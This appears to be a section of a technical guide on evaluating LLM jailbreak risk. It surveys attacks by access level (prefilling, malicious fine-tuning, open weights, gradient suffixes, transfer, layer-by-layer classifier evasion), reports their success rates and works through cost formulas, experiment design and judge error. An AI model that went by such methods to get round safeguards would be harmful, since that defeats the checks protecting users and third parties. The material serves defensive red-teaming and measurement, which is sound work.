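The best-known attacks on these features date from 2024. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) adapted their attack to the features each model's interface offered. On GPT-4o, they combined a handwritten prompt with a random search that used token probabilities as its score. The attack succeeded on all 50 requests, with up to 10,000 steps and ten restarts per request.

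In their tests on Llama 2 7B, an open model, the handwritten prompt alone succeeded on none of the 50 requests. Adding the search raised this to half. When they also started the harder searches from solutions to easier requests, they succeeded on all 50.

Prefilling can make such a search unnecessary. Normally, a model chooses the first token of its reply from the distribution P(y₁ | x), where x is the request. If the attacker writes the first k tokens, the model's own text begins with

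P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ),

where ŷ₁ to ŷₖ are the attacker's tokens. Safety training often teaches a model to refuse at the very start of its reply, and prefilling skips that point. Andriushchenko and colleagues used prefilling and a custom system prompt against five Claude models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and succeeded on all 50 requests to each. The judge, GPT-4, wrongly marked about 20% of Claude 2.1's responses as successes, but made few such errors on the other models.

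Providers have since removed some of these controls. OpenAI had already changed its logit bias setting, which makes chosen tokens more or less likely, so that it no longer affected the reported probabilities. This change disabled two earlier attacks. Anthropic does not allow prefilling on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject changes to the settings that control randomness. These changes remove options that attackers have used, though the release notes do not present them as safety measures.

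A provider can withdraw such a feature without retraining the model, and it sees every request made while the feature is available. A tester should check the documentation for the exact model, because an older model may still offer a control that its successor lacks. Anthropic still tests its models against prefilling, and found Sonnet 5 slightly more susceptible to it than Sonnet 4.6.

### A fine-tuning service

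A fine-tuning service lets a customer upload examples and use a version of the model trained on them. An attacker can use this to weaken the model's safety training. The altered model may then answer a harmful request asked plainly, so the attack is not strictly a jailbreak, but a provider that sells fine-tuning still needs to include this attacker in its threat model.

With fine-tuning, an attacker pays for training once instead of making many uncertain tries. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The average cost per harmful answer then falls with every further request.

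The provider receives the training examples and hosts the fine-tuned model, so it can inspect both, keep its safeguard classifiers running and delete the model. But the classifiers may not be enough. In *Trojan-Speak* (2026), a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers almost every time.

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026. In July, OpenAI stopped new training for customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers will lose the ability to train new models on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, so an attacker who trained one earlier could still use it. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models for 23 October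 2026, so the ten-example result is only of historical interest.

### Downloadable weights

An attacker who downloads the weights pays for hardware instead of queries. The developer can't monitor or control a private copy, so the attacker can run it without safeguard classifiers and prefill its replies.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open models on 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They made 115 tries per request, using five versions of each of 23 kinds of prefilled opening. They counted a try as successful only if two judge models both rated the response as strongly helpful for the harmful purpose.

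The researchers highlighted six large, recent models. With all 115 tries, the attack succeeded on nearly 100% of requests for almost all of these models, and on 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. With five tries, the best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for four of the other models. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

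The researchers also sent each request 115 times without prefilling, which shows how much of the success came from repetition. The latest version of DeepSeek-R1 that they tested gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests this way, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused far more often without prefilling, yet the best single kind of prefilled opening succeeded on over 90% of requests. This gap cannot be explained by the judge mistaking ordinary refusals for harmful answers, because that would also have raised the success rate without prefilling.

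An attacker with the weights can also disable the model's refusals directly. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) cites earlier findings that refusals depend heavily on a few thousand neurons, the network's small computing units. Removing these neurons can undo safety training with little effect on the model's other abilities. Suppressing a single pattern of internal activity can have a similar effect.

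The paper proposes a defence that gradually switches off these neurons during further safety training, so that refusals depend on more of the model. In tests on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, it cut the success rate of some attacks by up to 90%. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude attackers who fine-tune the model, although anyone who can remove its neurons can also retrain it. Their results therefore do not show that a model will stay safe once people can download it.

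A high attack success rate on an open model matters only if the model can provide something harmful. For example, a jailbroken model that knows little about weapons is little help in building one. Struppek and colleagues point out that open models have been catching up with closed ones in capability, which makes the same weakness more serious.

### Gradient search and transfer

White-box access also allows gradient search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, which looks for a suffix, a short string of text after the request, that makes a cooperative reply more likely. Nasr and colleagues explain that its 256,000 queries come from 500 steps of 512 queries each, for a suffix of only 20 tokens. The attacker can run all of these queries on their own hardware.

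This method is now mainly a historical guide to what attackers can achieve, because other searches often do as well or better. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend working directly with text. Against RPO, a defence that adds protective text to the prompt, their gradient search succeeded on 96% of requests and their attacker model, trained on feedback, on 98%. But gradient methods are improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

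An attacker can sometimes use an open model to prepare an attack on a closed one, which is called transfer. Transfer can work when both models have similar weaknesses, perhaps because they were trained on similar text or safety examples. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that some suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial ones, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used transfer against some Claude 3 models in 2024.

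With transfer, the attacker does most of the work where the provider cannot see it. If the library's attacker practised 5,000 times on a similar public model and sent the ten best messages to the library's assistant, staff would see only ten of the 5,010 attempts. But the attacker would get less feedback from the real target, and a message that worked on the public model might fail because the library's system prompt or classifiers are different.

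Recent transfer rates for closed commercial products are hard to find. The best recent evidence comes from guarded systems that McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built from open models for *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*. Their staged attack, STACK, succeeded on 33% of requests when they developed it on one system and used it on another. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) call this initial evidence that an attack can work without any access to the target during development. The result does not establish a rate for ChatGPT or Claude.

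A threat model should therefore list the public models that resemble the target, including any the developer built it from. For the same reason, McKenzie and colleagues recommend keeping a provider's filter models clearly separate from public ones.

### Measured results by access

The table collects the most useful results for each level of access. Percentages are shares of requests unless the table specifies otherwise.

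| Access | Target and year | Attacker's budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| App or API | Claude Fable 5, 2026 (SC Media) | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours in total | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| API, text only | GPT-5.2, 2026 (Hung and colleagues) | Up to six conversations per request, with several variants of each message | 93% |
| API with token probabilities | GPT-4o, 2024 (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Up to 10,000 search steps and ten restarts per request | 100% |
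| API with prefilling | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | A prefilled reply and a custom system prompt, with no search | 100% |
| Fine-tuning service | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 (Qi and colleagues) | Ten examples, under $0.20 | Undid the safety training |
| Fine-tuning service | Claude Haiku 4.5, 2026 (*Trojan-Speak*) | One fine-tuned model, with scores averaged over five answers per question | Nearly all answers passed the classifiers |
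| Weights | Six large open models, 2026 (Struppek and colleagues) | 115 prefilled tries per request | 75% to nearly 100% |

These rows can't be used to rank access levels, models or companies, because the requests, judges and safeguards around each model differed between tests. The attack on GPT-5.2 was different from the one on GPT-4o and had no access to token probabilities, so the results of 93% and 100% don't show that the newer model is safer. The bug bounty result counts jailbreaks found by a crowd, while most other rows count requests that one method could get answered, so it doesn't show that text-only attacks rarely succeed.

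Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. To measure how much a feature helps attackers, a tester should keep the model, requests, judge and number of tries the same and run the test with and without the feature, as Struppek and colleagues did for prefilling.

### What knowledge of the safeguards adds

Knowledge of the safeguards can help an attacker even without more access. McKenzie and colleagues built systems with three layers: a request filter, a safety-trained model and an answer filter. Their strongest filter was Gemma 2, an ordinary language model, with a few examples in its prompt. A conventional attack that rewrites requests persuasively succeeded on none of the requests in ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests. STACK, which attacks one layer at a time, succeeded on 71% when the attacker could see which layer had blocked each attempt.

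Knowing which layer blocked an attempt can save an attacker many tries. Suppose a system has three layers, and each lets through one attempt in 100, independently of the others. Only one attempt in a million passes all three, so an attacker who learns nothing from failures needs a million tries on average. An attacker who knows which layer blocked each attempt can solve the layers in turn and keep what worked, which takes about 100 tries per layer, or 300 in all. Real layers are not independent, and a change that gets past one may undo the solution to another, so the actual saving could be much smaller.

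The rise from 0% to 71% does not measure the value of knowledge alone, because STACK is also a different method. The drop from 71% to 33% in the transfer test is a fairer comparison, but the attacker lost all access to the target during development as well as the information about layers.

The test systems also differed from commercial ones. McKenzie and colleagues probably used much smaller models than real products do, and trained their filters on less data. But they favoured the defender by letting the filters block 15% of harmless requests, which would be unacceptable in most products. More tests on real products would help show how far the result applies. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested defences on live services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

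The researchers recommend that providers hide which layer blocked a request. Every refusal should look the same and take the same time to arrive, since a very fast refusal shows that a filter blocked the request before the model started writing. This makes refusals less helpful to honest developers, who might want the kind of explanation Anthropic's API now provides. A refusal category identifies a topic but not necessarily a layer, so a provider could give the category and still hide the layer.

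Nasr and colleagues measured more cleanly how much knowledge of a defence helps an attacker. They attacked MELON, a defence against prompt injection that runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent still takes the same actions, MELON flags them, because they probably came from instructions hidden in a document. A search attack that knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew fully how the defence worked.

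The attacker's failure rate thus fell from 24% to 5%. This was a test of prompt injection on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the gain against a jailbreak defence might differ. The attacker also knew the defence's exact design, which is more than a published specification would reveal. The search did well even without that knowledge, so keeping the design secret would not have made MELON secure.

Computer security normally assumes that the attacker knows how a system works, and Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human testers details of every defence. Human testing matters because people can find attacks that software misses. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time. Anyone who can run only one human trial should brief the participants fully, because if they fail, less informed attackers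 of similar skill would probably fail too.

### When learning the rules pays

An attacker who studies a model's rules spends time or money in the hope of needing fewer tries. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time or money each try takes.

Let p be the chance that one try succeeds, and E the expected number of tries up to the first success. The attacker always makes one try. With probability 1 − p it fails and they are back where they started, so

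E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

If each try costs c, the expected cost of success is c/p. If knowledge raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the attacker can expect to save

c(1/p₀ − 1/p₁).

Learning a model's rules is worthwhile if it costs less than the tries it saves. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p₀ = 0.01 for an attacker who doesn't know the rules and p₁ = 0.05 for one who does. The uninformed attacker needs 100 tries on average and the informed one needs 20. At one cent a try, knowing the rules saves the attacker $0.80, which hardly justifies an hour of reading.

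Detection can change whether knowledge of the rules is worth the time spent reading them. If the attacker loses an account on one try in 20, and replacing it costs $40, the expected cost of a try rises by $2. Knowledge that saves 80 tries then saves about $160. If the attacker values the reading time at $20, reading breaks even when a try costs $20/80, or 25 cents.

The attacker's access therefore affects how useful it is to know the model's rules. A person with the weights can retry for a fraction of a cent with no risk of detection, so they may do better to keep searching. A reader using the library's chat window has more reason to study the rules first, because every failed message could attract attention.

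Knowing the rules also saves few attempts when an attack already works well. In the airline experiment by Nakash and colleagues, removing the component that read the policy lowered the success rate from 70% to 55% per attempt. By the formula, reading the policy saved about 0.4 attempts (1/0.55 − 1/0.70). The same 15-percentage-point increase from a starting rate of 1% would have saved about 94 attempts.

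Like the formula for n tries, this one assumes that tries are independent. It also assumes that the attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. With a limit of 200 messages, the uninformed attacker in the earlier example would succeed 87% of the time and the informed one over 99.9%, so knowledge would improve the chance of success as well as reduce the cost. Both attackers' probabilities should be for the same request, because averages across requests hide differences in difficulty.

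#### Reusing a universal jailbreak

Now suppose the attacker wants answers to 50 requests instead of one and must search separately for each. With the same probabilities, an uninformed attacker needs 5,000 tries and an informed one needs 1,000. At one cent a try, the informed attacker saves $40, so spending $20 on reading is now worthwhile.

A universal jailbreak can reverse that conclusion. Suppose it takes ten times as many tries to find as a jailbreak for one request, or 1,000 tries without knowledge of the rules and 200 with it, and then works the first time on all 50 requests. The totals are 1,050 tries and 250. Knowledge of the rules saves 800 tries, which is only $8 at $0.01 a try, and the reading now costs more than that. At $2 a try, it would save $1,600 and the reading would still be well worth its cost. An attacker who copies the finished jailbreak from someone else can skip both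 the search and the reading.

Reuse also makes expensive searches more attractive. If finding a universal jailbreak costs F, the attacker uses it for m requests, and each try with it succeeds with probability r, the average cost per answer is

F/m + c/r.

Davies and colleagues spent roughly $330 on queries to get past Anthropic's classifiers. Spread over 1,000 questions, that would add only 33 cents to the cost of each answer.

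The provider can limit m by repairing the weakness quickly. If the uninformed attacker spends $10 on 1,000 one-cent tries and finds a universal jailbreak that works half the time, each answer costs 22 cents over 50 requests, compared with $1 for separate searches. If the provider repairs the weakness after five answers, each one costs $2.02, and separate searches would have been cheaper.

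## How to compare the two attackers fairly

The formula for when learning the rules is worthwhile uses the chance of success per try with and without knowledge of the rules. A tester can't take these figures from separate studies of search attacks and knowledge-informed attacks, because researchers usually test each attack under its own settings. The tester needs an experiment in which only the attacker's knowledge of the rules changes.

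### What to fix and what to vary

The tester first fixes the exact model version, system prompt, sampling settings and safeguard classifiers that both attackers will face. Both attackers then work through the same list of requests, all of which the specification must forbid. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, checked ten requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. One clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. An answer to an allowed request would count as a jailbreak for both attackers and make the difference between them harder to measure.

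Both attackers should also use the same model and the same instructions, except that only one is given the rules. *Fair ASR* used one attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for all its model-driven attacks, then repeated the comparison with a different model of similar size. This repeat is useful because some models may make better use of the rules than others. In the airline experiment by Nakash and colleagues, GPT-4o was the best attacker when it had the policy and a plan, while Qwen and DeepSeek models did better as plain users with neither. Human attackers cannot forget rules they have read, so the tester should randomly assign different people to each group.

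Each attacker then gets a small budget and a large one, which makes four runs. The results for the library assistant might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Up to 10 messages per request | Up to 200 messages per request |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the rules** | 30 of 200 requests (15%) | 100 of 200 requests (50%) |
| **With the rules** | 50 of 200 requests (25%) | 106 of 200 requests (53%) |

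The rules add 10 percentage points at the small budget and 3 at the large one. Raising the budget adds 35 points without the rules and 28 with them. A tester who ran only the large budget without the rules and the small budget with them would find the search attacker 25 points ahead and could not tell how much the rules had helped.

The effect of a larger budget also depends on the attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with the same defence. Increasing the budget from one query to 100 raised the success rate of the attack based on code from 4.7% to 67.0%, but raised that of the attack based on changing characters by only 3.0 percentage points.

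The tester should also record preparation by logging the hours spent reading the rules and planning, the calls to the attacker model, and any trial messages to the target. Those trial messages count against the query budget. Attackers should prepare on requests that are not in the test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) chose their attack settings on about 15 separate requests. But one of the three models they used for this was also one they tested, so they warn that that model's results may look worse than they should.

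### Controls without a rule conflict

An attacker who has the rules also has more text to work from, and may write longer messages as a result. To control for this, the tester can give the uninformed attacker a document of the same length and format that doesn't help with the attack, such as four rules for shelving books.

The messages also need a control. For each message that sets one rule against another, the tester writes a second one of equal length and format with no conflict, much as Liu and colleagues did for their reasoning models. If the reader's original message says the neighbour is missing on a hike and asks for the loans, the control could describe the neighbour's walking holiday in as many words and make the same request. If both versions work equally often, the conflict doesn't make the attack more effective.

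If only the missing-hiker story works, the conflict is the likely cause, but the story is also more emotional, and emotion alone might have some effect. In the airline experiment, an attacker who relied on emotional appeals succeeded in 50% of attempts and a plain user in 42.5%, a difference of only six attempts in 80. A third version could test the effect of emotion by making the reader just as upset about something that no rule covers.

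Finally, the tester should resend each plain request as many times as the attackers are allowed to try. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, sampling 50 responses to each with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as harmful. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about 50 tries each, and the best scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition alone might explain most of that method's success.

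### What each measure leaves out

No single number covers everything a threat model needs, so the tester should record several.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Successful tries divided by all tries | Whether a few easy requests supplied most of the successes |
| Success within k attempts | Share of requests answered at least once in k tries | How many tries failed, and whether the attack would work again |
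| Universality | Share of requests that one unchanged attack gets answered | The work of finding that attack, and the danger from an attacker who needs only one answer |
| Usefulness of the answer | A score for how far the answer serves the forbidden goal | How rarely the attacker gets such an answer |
| Expert hours | Skilled time spent on preparation and on the attack | How easily somebody else could copy the result |
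| Money | Total spending on queries, helper models and hardware | The skill and access that the attacker already had |
| Blocked queries | Number of inputs or outputs that the safeguards stopped | Practice on a private model, which the provider never sees |

Success within k attempts can come from a larger set of tries. If a request succeeded on c of n independent tries, Nakash and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one success in k tries as

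1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. With one success in four tries, the estimate for two tries is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Like the formula for n tries, this doesn't work for an attacker who learns from each reply, so the tester has to run that attacker from the start several times.

Measures of an attacker's effort should include failed requests. *Fair ASR* counts each failed request as using the whole budget when it calculates the average number of calls to the target. It also reports calls to the attacker model separately instead of converting everything into computing power, since two attacks that use equal computing power can differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to the provider.

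### How one data set can give two rankings

*Fair ASR* compared Best-of-N with TAP on 200 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Best-of-N makes random changes, while TAP uses an attacker model to explore several lines of revision and drop the weakest. With five calls to the target, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

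Even at 100 calls, the ranking depends on the measure. Best-of-N succeeded on more requests and needed no attacker model, but it used an average of 27.4 calls to the target, compared with 16.2 for TAP. TAP would suit someone who fears detection, and Best-of-N would suit someone who has plenty of accounts but no attacker model.

The same can happen with the library's two attackers. At ten messages per request, the informed attacker leads by 50 successes to 30. But if preparing the informed attacker took five hours of expert time and preparing the search attacker took one, the informed attacker achieved 10 successes per expert hour and the search attacker 30. Both rankings are correct, but the first matters more to the library's staff because their safeguards limit messages rather than preparation time.

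### A worked example with 200 requests

Suppose first that the tester gave each attacker 200 different requests. The search attacker succeeded on 30 (15%) and the informed attacker on 50 (25%), a difference of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/200) ≈ 0.040.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 2 to 18 points. The rules probably helped, but the data are almost as consistent with a trivial benefit as with a large one. The informed attacker may also have drawn easier requests, which could explain some of the difference.

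Giving both attackers the same 200 requests removes that last problem. Each request now has a pair of results, which might fall out as follows:

| | Informed attacker succeeds | Informed attacker fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Search attacker succeeds** | 24 | 6 |
| **Search attacker fails** | 26 | 144 |

The totals are still 30 and 50. But 168 requests had the same result for both attackers, so only the other 32 show any difference between them. The informed attacker won 26 of these and the search attacker won 6. If b and c are those two counts and n is the number of requests, the standard error is

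√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(32 − 2) / 200 ≈ 0.027.

The interval narrows to about 5 to 15 points. McNemar's test assumes that the rules make no difference, so each of the 32 requests is equally likely to favour either attacker. If that were true, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 6 would occur in about one in 1,900 experiments.

A tester who used the same requests for both attackers but applied the first formula would get the wider interval and lose much of the benefit of pairing. Pairing helps because a request that is hard for one attacker is usually hard for the other. If the two attackers succeeded on entirely different requests, the paired interval would be wider than the unpaired one.

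Both formulas treat the 200 requests as independent. If the list has ten wordings of each of 20 questions, it contains much less information than 200 separate questions would, and the true interval is wider. To account for this, the tester can repeatedly resample whole questions, with all their wordings, and recalculate the difference each time.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) focuses on rare failures, for which small samples are especially weak evidence. If neither attacker got an answer to any of the 200 requests, either attacker's true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, so a test of that size could not show which attacker was more dangerous.

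### Errors of automatic judges

These intervals allow for chance in the choice of requests but assume that the judge is always right. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of its errors when each request gets one response. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

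measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. Solving for α gives true rates of 11.8% and 23.5% for the measured 15% and 25%, so the real difference is slightly larger than the measured one.

Suppose that replies to the missing-hiker story are long and sympathetic, and that the judge wrongly accepts 15% of the failures among them. The informed attacker's true rate is then only 13.3%, and nearly all of its lead disappears. Using the same judge for both attackers therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, a judge is 80% accurate on two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

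Studies disagree about how good the available judges are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses and found that several, including those from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, agreed well with the labels. *JailMeter* (2026) found that only 52.7% of the responses HarmBench's method marked as successes were real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested a purpose-built classifier and three general chat models on 596 labelled responses. The classifier recognised 97.4% of real successes, and the chat models between 6% and 65%.

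*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for automatic judges. People labelled 6,642 responses from attacks on four open models, and four automatic judges agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than chance. Best-of-N makes many attempts, which gives a judge more chances to count a failure as a success. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for these false successes and the lowest afterwards.

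That study labeled only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the near-chance accuracy applies to a difficult subset. The paper's counts of harmful and harmless responses also contradict the percentages printed beside them. The result is a good reason to check a judge, but it does not show that automatic judging is generally no better than chance.

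Part of the disagreement may come from how common real successes were in each set. If a judge accepts 90% of real successes and 5% of failures, its precision (the share of accepted responses that are real successes) is about 95% when half of all responses are real successes, but only 49% when one in 20 is. A tester therefore can't reuse a judge's precision from another study. People should label a random sample of each attacker's responses, including apparent failures, without knowing which attacker produced them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several apparent successes per request instead of stopping at the first.

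### Two large evaluations from 2026

The benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons and the robustness review by Xu and colleagues both tested many attacks on many models, but neither was designed to isolate the effect of an attacker knowing a model's rules.

| | Maple and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Black-box, with one message and no chance to adapt | 13 black-box and white-box attacks with their original settings, and up to 20 turns |
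| Targets | Eight open-weight models | Ten open and closed models |
| Requests | 264, covering 11 kinds of hazard | 200 from HarmBench |
| Success | Share of responses that break a safety standard | Share of requests that yield a harmful answer, plus consistency, transfer and cost |
| Judge | Several language models, checked against 859 labelled responses | GPT-4o and a safeguard model, with people settling disagreements |

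Maple and colleagues sent every request both plainly and inside each attack. The attacks raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the plain requests. Role-play and template attacks had the highest success rate, at 35.7% of responses. For requests about violent crime, the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67%.

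For most hazards, a response breaks the benchmark's standard if it gives practical help or treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. Some responses counted as violations may therefore contain nothing useful to an attacker.

The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. On the labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses even if all of them were safe. It flagged far fewer, so its error rates on the benchmark must have been different, and nobody can use the measured rates to correct the results. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed closely on which were unsafe, but only one person labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise.

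Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier evaluations had judged attacks by success rate alone, which can mislead. In their own tests, ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate, 66.6%, but was the least consistent when repeated. The adaptive attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues averaged 57.7%, was the most consistent and transferred best to other models. But it used about 444,000 tokens per request on Llama 3 8B, compared with 5,700 for ReNeLLM. Average success also varied by target model, from 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini to 61.9% on Mistral 7B.

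The consistency score is easy to misread. It measures how much an attack's success rate varies, so an attack that always fails gets the same perfect score as one that always succeeds.

Xu and colleagues checked their judges against 300 responses labelled by experts. The best judge, a panel of three language-model agents that vote, gave an attack success rate within 0.34 percentage points of the rate from the expert labels, and the safeguard model LlamaGuard came within 8.33. Comparing overall rates can make a judge look more accurate than it is, because ten false successes and ten missed ones would cancel out. In the main evaluation, people reviewed only the cases where the two automatic judges disagreed, so they would not have caught errors that both judges made.

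### Common failures and their signs

If a model does well on a fixed list of attacks but badly once attackers can revise their messages, that is a sign of overreliance on the list. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the drop in unsafe responses in the MLCommons benchmark, one of which is that the larger models may have learned to recognise known jailbreaks by their form. A tester can check this by putting harmless requests into the same formats. If the model refuses those too, it is reacting to the format, and an attack in an unfamiliar format might still work.

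A related worry is that developers can train on public requests. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench, average attack success fell by 28 percentage points. It also fell by 26 points on new requests, so the models had not simply memorised the test. But both tests used the same attack methods, so the results do not show how the models would handle new methods.

Studies of the same attack can report very different success rates because their budgets differ. Xu and colleagues found that Best-of-N succeeded on 11% of requests to Llama 3 8B, while Hughes and colleagues reached 100% with up to 10,000 tries. Xu and colleagues' runs used about 29,000 tokens per request, far too few for 10,000 tries. Budgets can also differ within a study. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* sets out rules for fair comparison, yet allows between 5 and 80 queries per run depending on the type of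 attack. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for a gradient search, but counted the best of 392 responses for its own attack and only one response for the gradient search. Plotting success at every number of tries up to a shared limit would make these differences visible.

A lenient judge can count a response as a success even when it contains nothing the attacker wanted, and the success rate is often high with no attack at all. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because studies set different thresholds for success. Some count any response without an explicit refusal, while others require an answer that achieves the harmful aim.

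Testing a model without its safeguard classifiers is misleading when users can reach it only through them, because a jailbreak can work in the laboratory but fail in the product. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated control rooms, lets researchers switch ten layers of safeguards on and off separately, so they can distinguish the model's own resistance from the protection the safeguards add. Researchers can also choose whether the attacker sees brief summaries or the full state of the system.

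The library's tester should likewise run both attackers with the classifiers on and off, and let them adapt to each setting, because the safeguards could change which attacker does better. A classifier that blocks the first hundred rewordings gives the search attacker little to learn from. One that checks replies for borrowing records could block the reply even when the missing-hiker story has led the model to include them.

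## How to choose safeguards and judge a reported jailbreak

Most safeguards work better against one of the library's attackers than the other, though a classifier that checks replies for borrowing records could stop both. Suspending a card after three refusals ends most searches, but it may not stop a reader who has studied the four rules, who may need only two messages. Asking staff to confirm an emergency defeats the story of the missing hiker, but it doesn't stop a reader who has tried 150 wordings and found one that gets the records without a story.

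| Safeguard | Main target | Honest users it may affect | Attacker it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to reason about its rules | Informed attacker | People whose requests resemble known attacks | Someone whose false story reads exactly like a true one |
| Fixed limits that no context overrides | Informed attacker | People with a good reason to want the forbidden answer | Someone who disguises what they are asking for |
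| Checking claims against outside sources | Informed attacker | People who can't prove a true claim | A trusted insider, or a thief with a trusted account |
| Safeguard classifiers | Searching attacker | People whose work resembles misuse | Someone who can afford a long search for the classifier's errors |
| Limits on feedback | Searching attacker | Refused users, who can't tell what to change | Someone who practises on a similar model |
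| Account bans | Searching attacker | Heavy users who set off several false alarms | Someone with many accounts, or with one good message |
| Monitoring across many queries | Searching attacker | People whose false alarms form a pattern | Someone who sends very few queries |

### Safeguards against an informed attacker

An informed attacker invents a context in which the rules seem to favour answering. A developer can train the model to reason about its rules before it answers, which may help it recognise that the context is invented. OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses this approach. It helped o1 resist jailbreaks but did not stop all of them.

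Developers shouldn't expect greater capability alone to make a model much more robust to jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI described a competition in which more capable models were only slightly more robust. Much larger gains came from companies' targeted work, such as separate classifiers and extra training. Even so, his team had jailbroken every model it had tested.

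A fixed limit makes a false story useless to an attacker. If the library assistant never reveals another reader's loans, privacy takes priority in every context, and a false context can't reverse that priority. In July 2026, Anthropic published such limits for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5. The classifiers should block, for example, every request to write ransomware or sabotage a power grid. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the forbidden techniques, such as getting past security software, but it does not report how many legitimate requests the limits block.

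A fixed limit works only if the model or classifier recognises the forbidden request. A safer option is for the library to give the assistant a lookup tool that returns only the loans on the reader's own card. No message could then extract the neighbour's loans. A developer can't do the same for dangerous knowledge that is already in a model's weights.

Checking claims can separate an honest user from a liar who sends the same text. Tang and colleagues' proposal to check claims against outside sources remains untested, but a provider can also check who the user is. Anthropic's July list includes high-risk activities that are legitimate only for the right person with authorisation, such as breaking into a client's systems to test them. Fable 5 should refuse to help anyone with these until Anthropic has better controls on who gets access. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful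 AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that by October the company was expanding a programme that gives vetted security professionals fewer safeguards.

### Safeguards against a searching attacker

Classifiers lower the chance that any one try succeeds. The other safeguards against search reduce the number of tries or how much the attacker learns from each one.

Providers cannot withhold all feedback from attackers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request, the company notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This helps honest users, but an attacker also learns from it that the attempt failed, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed no other feedback.

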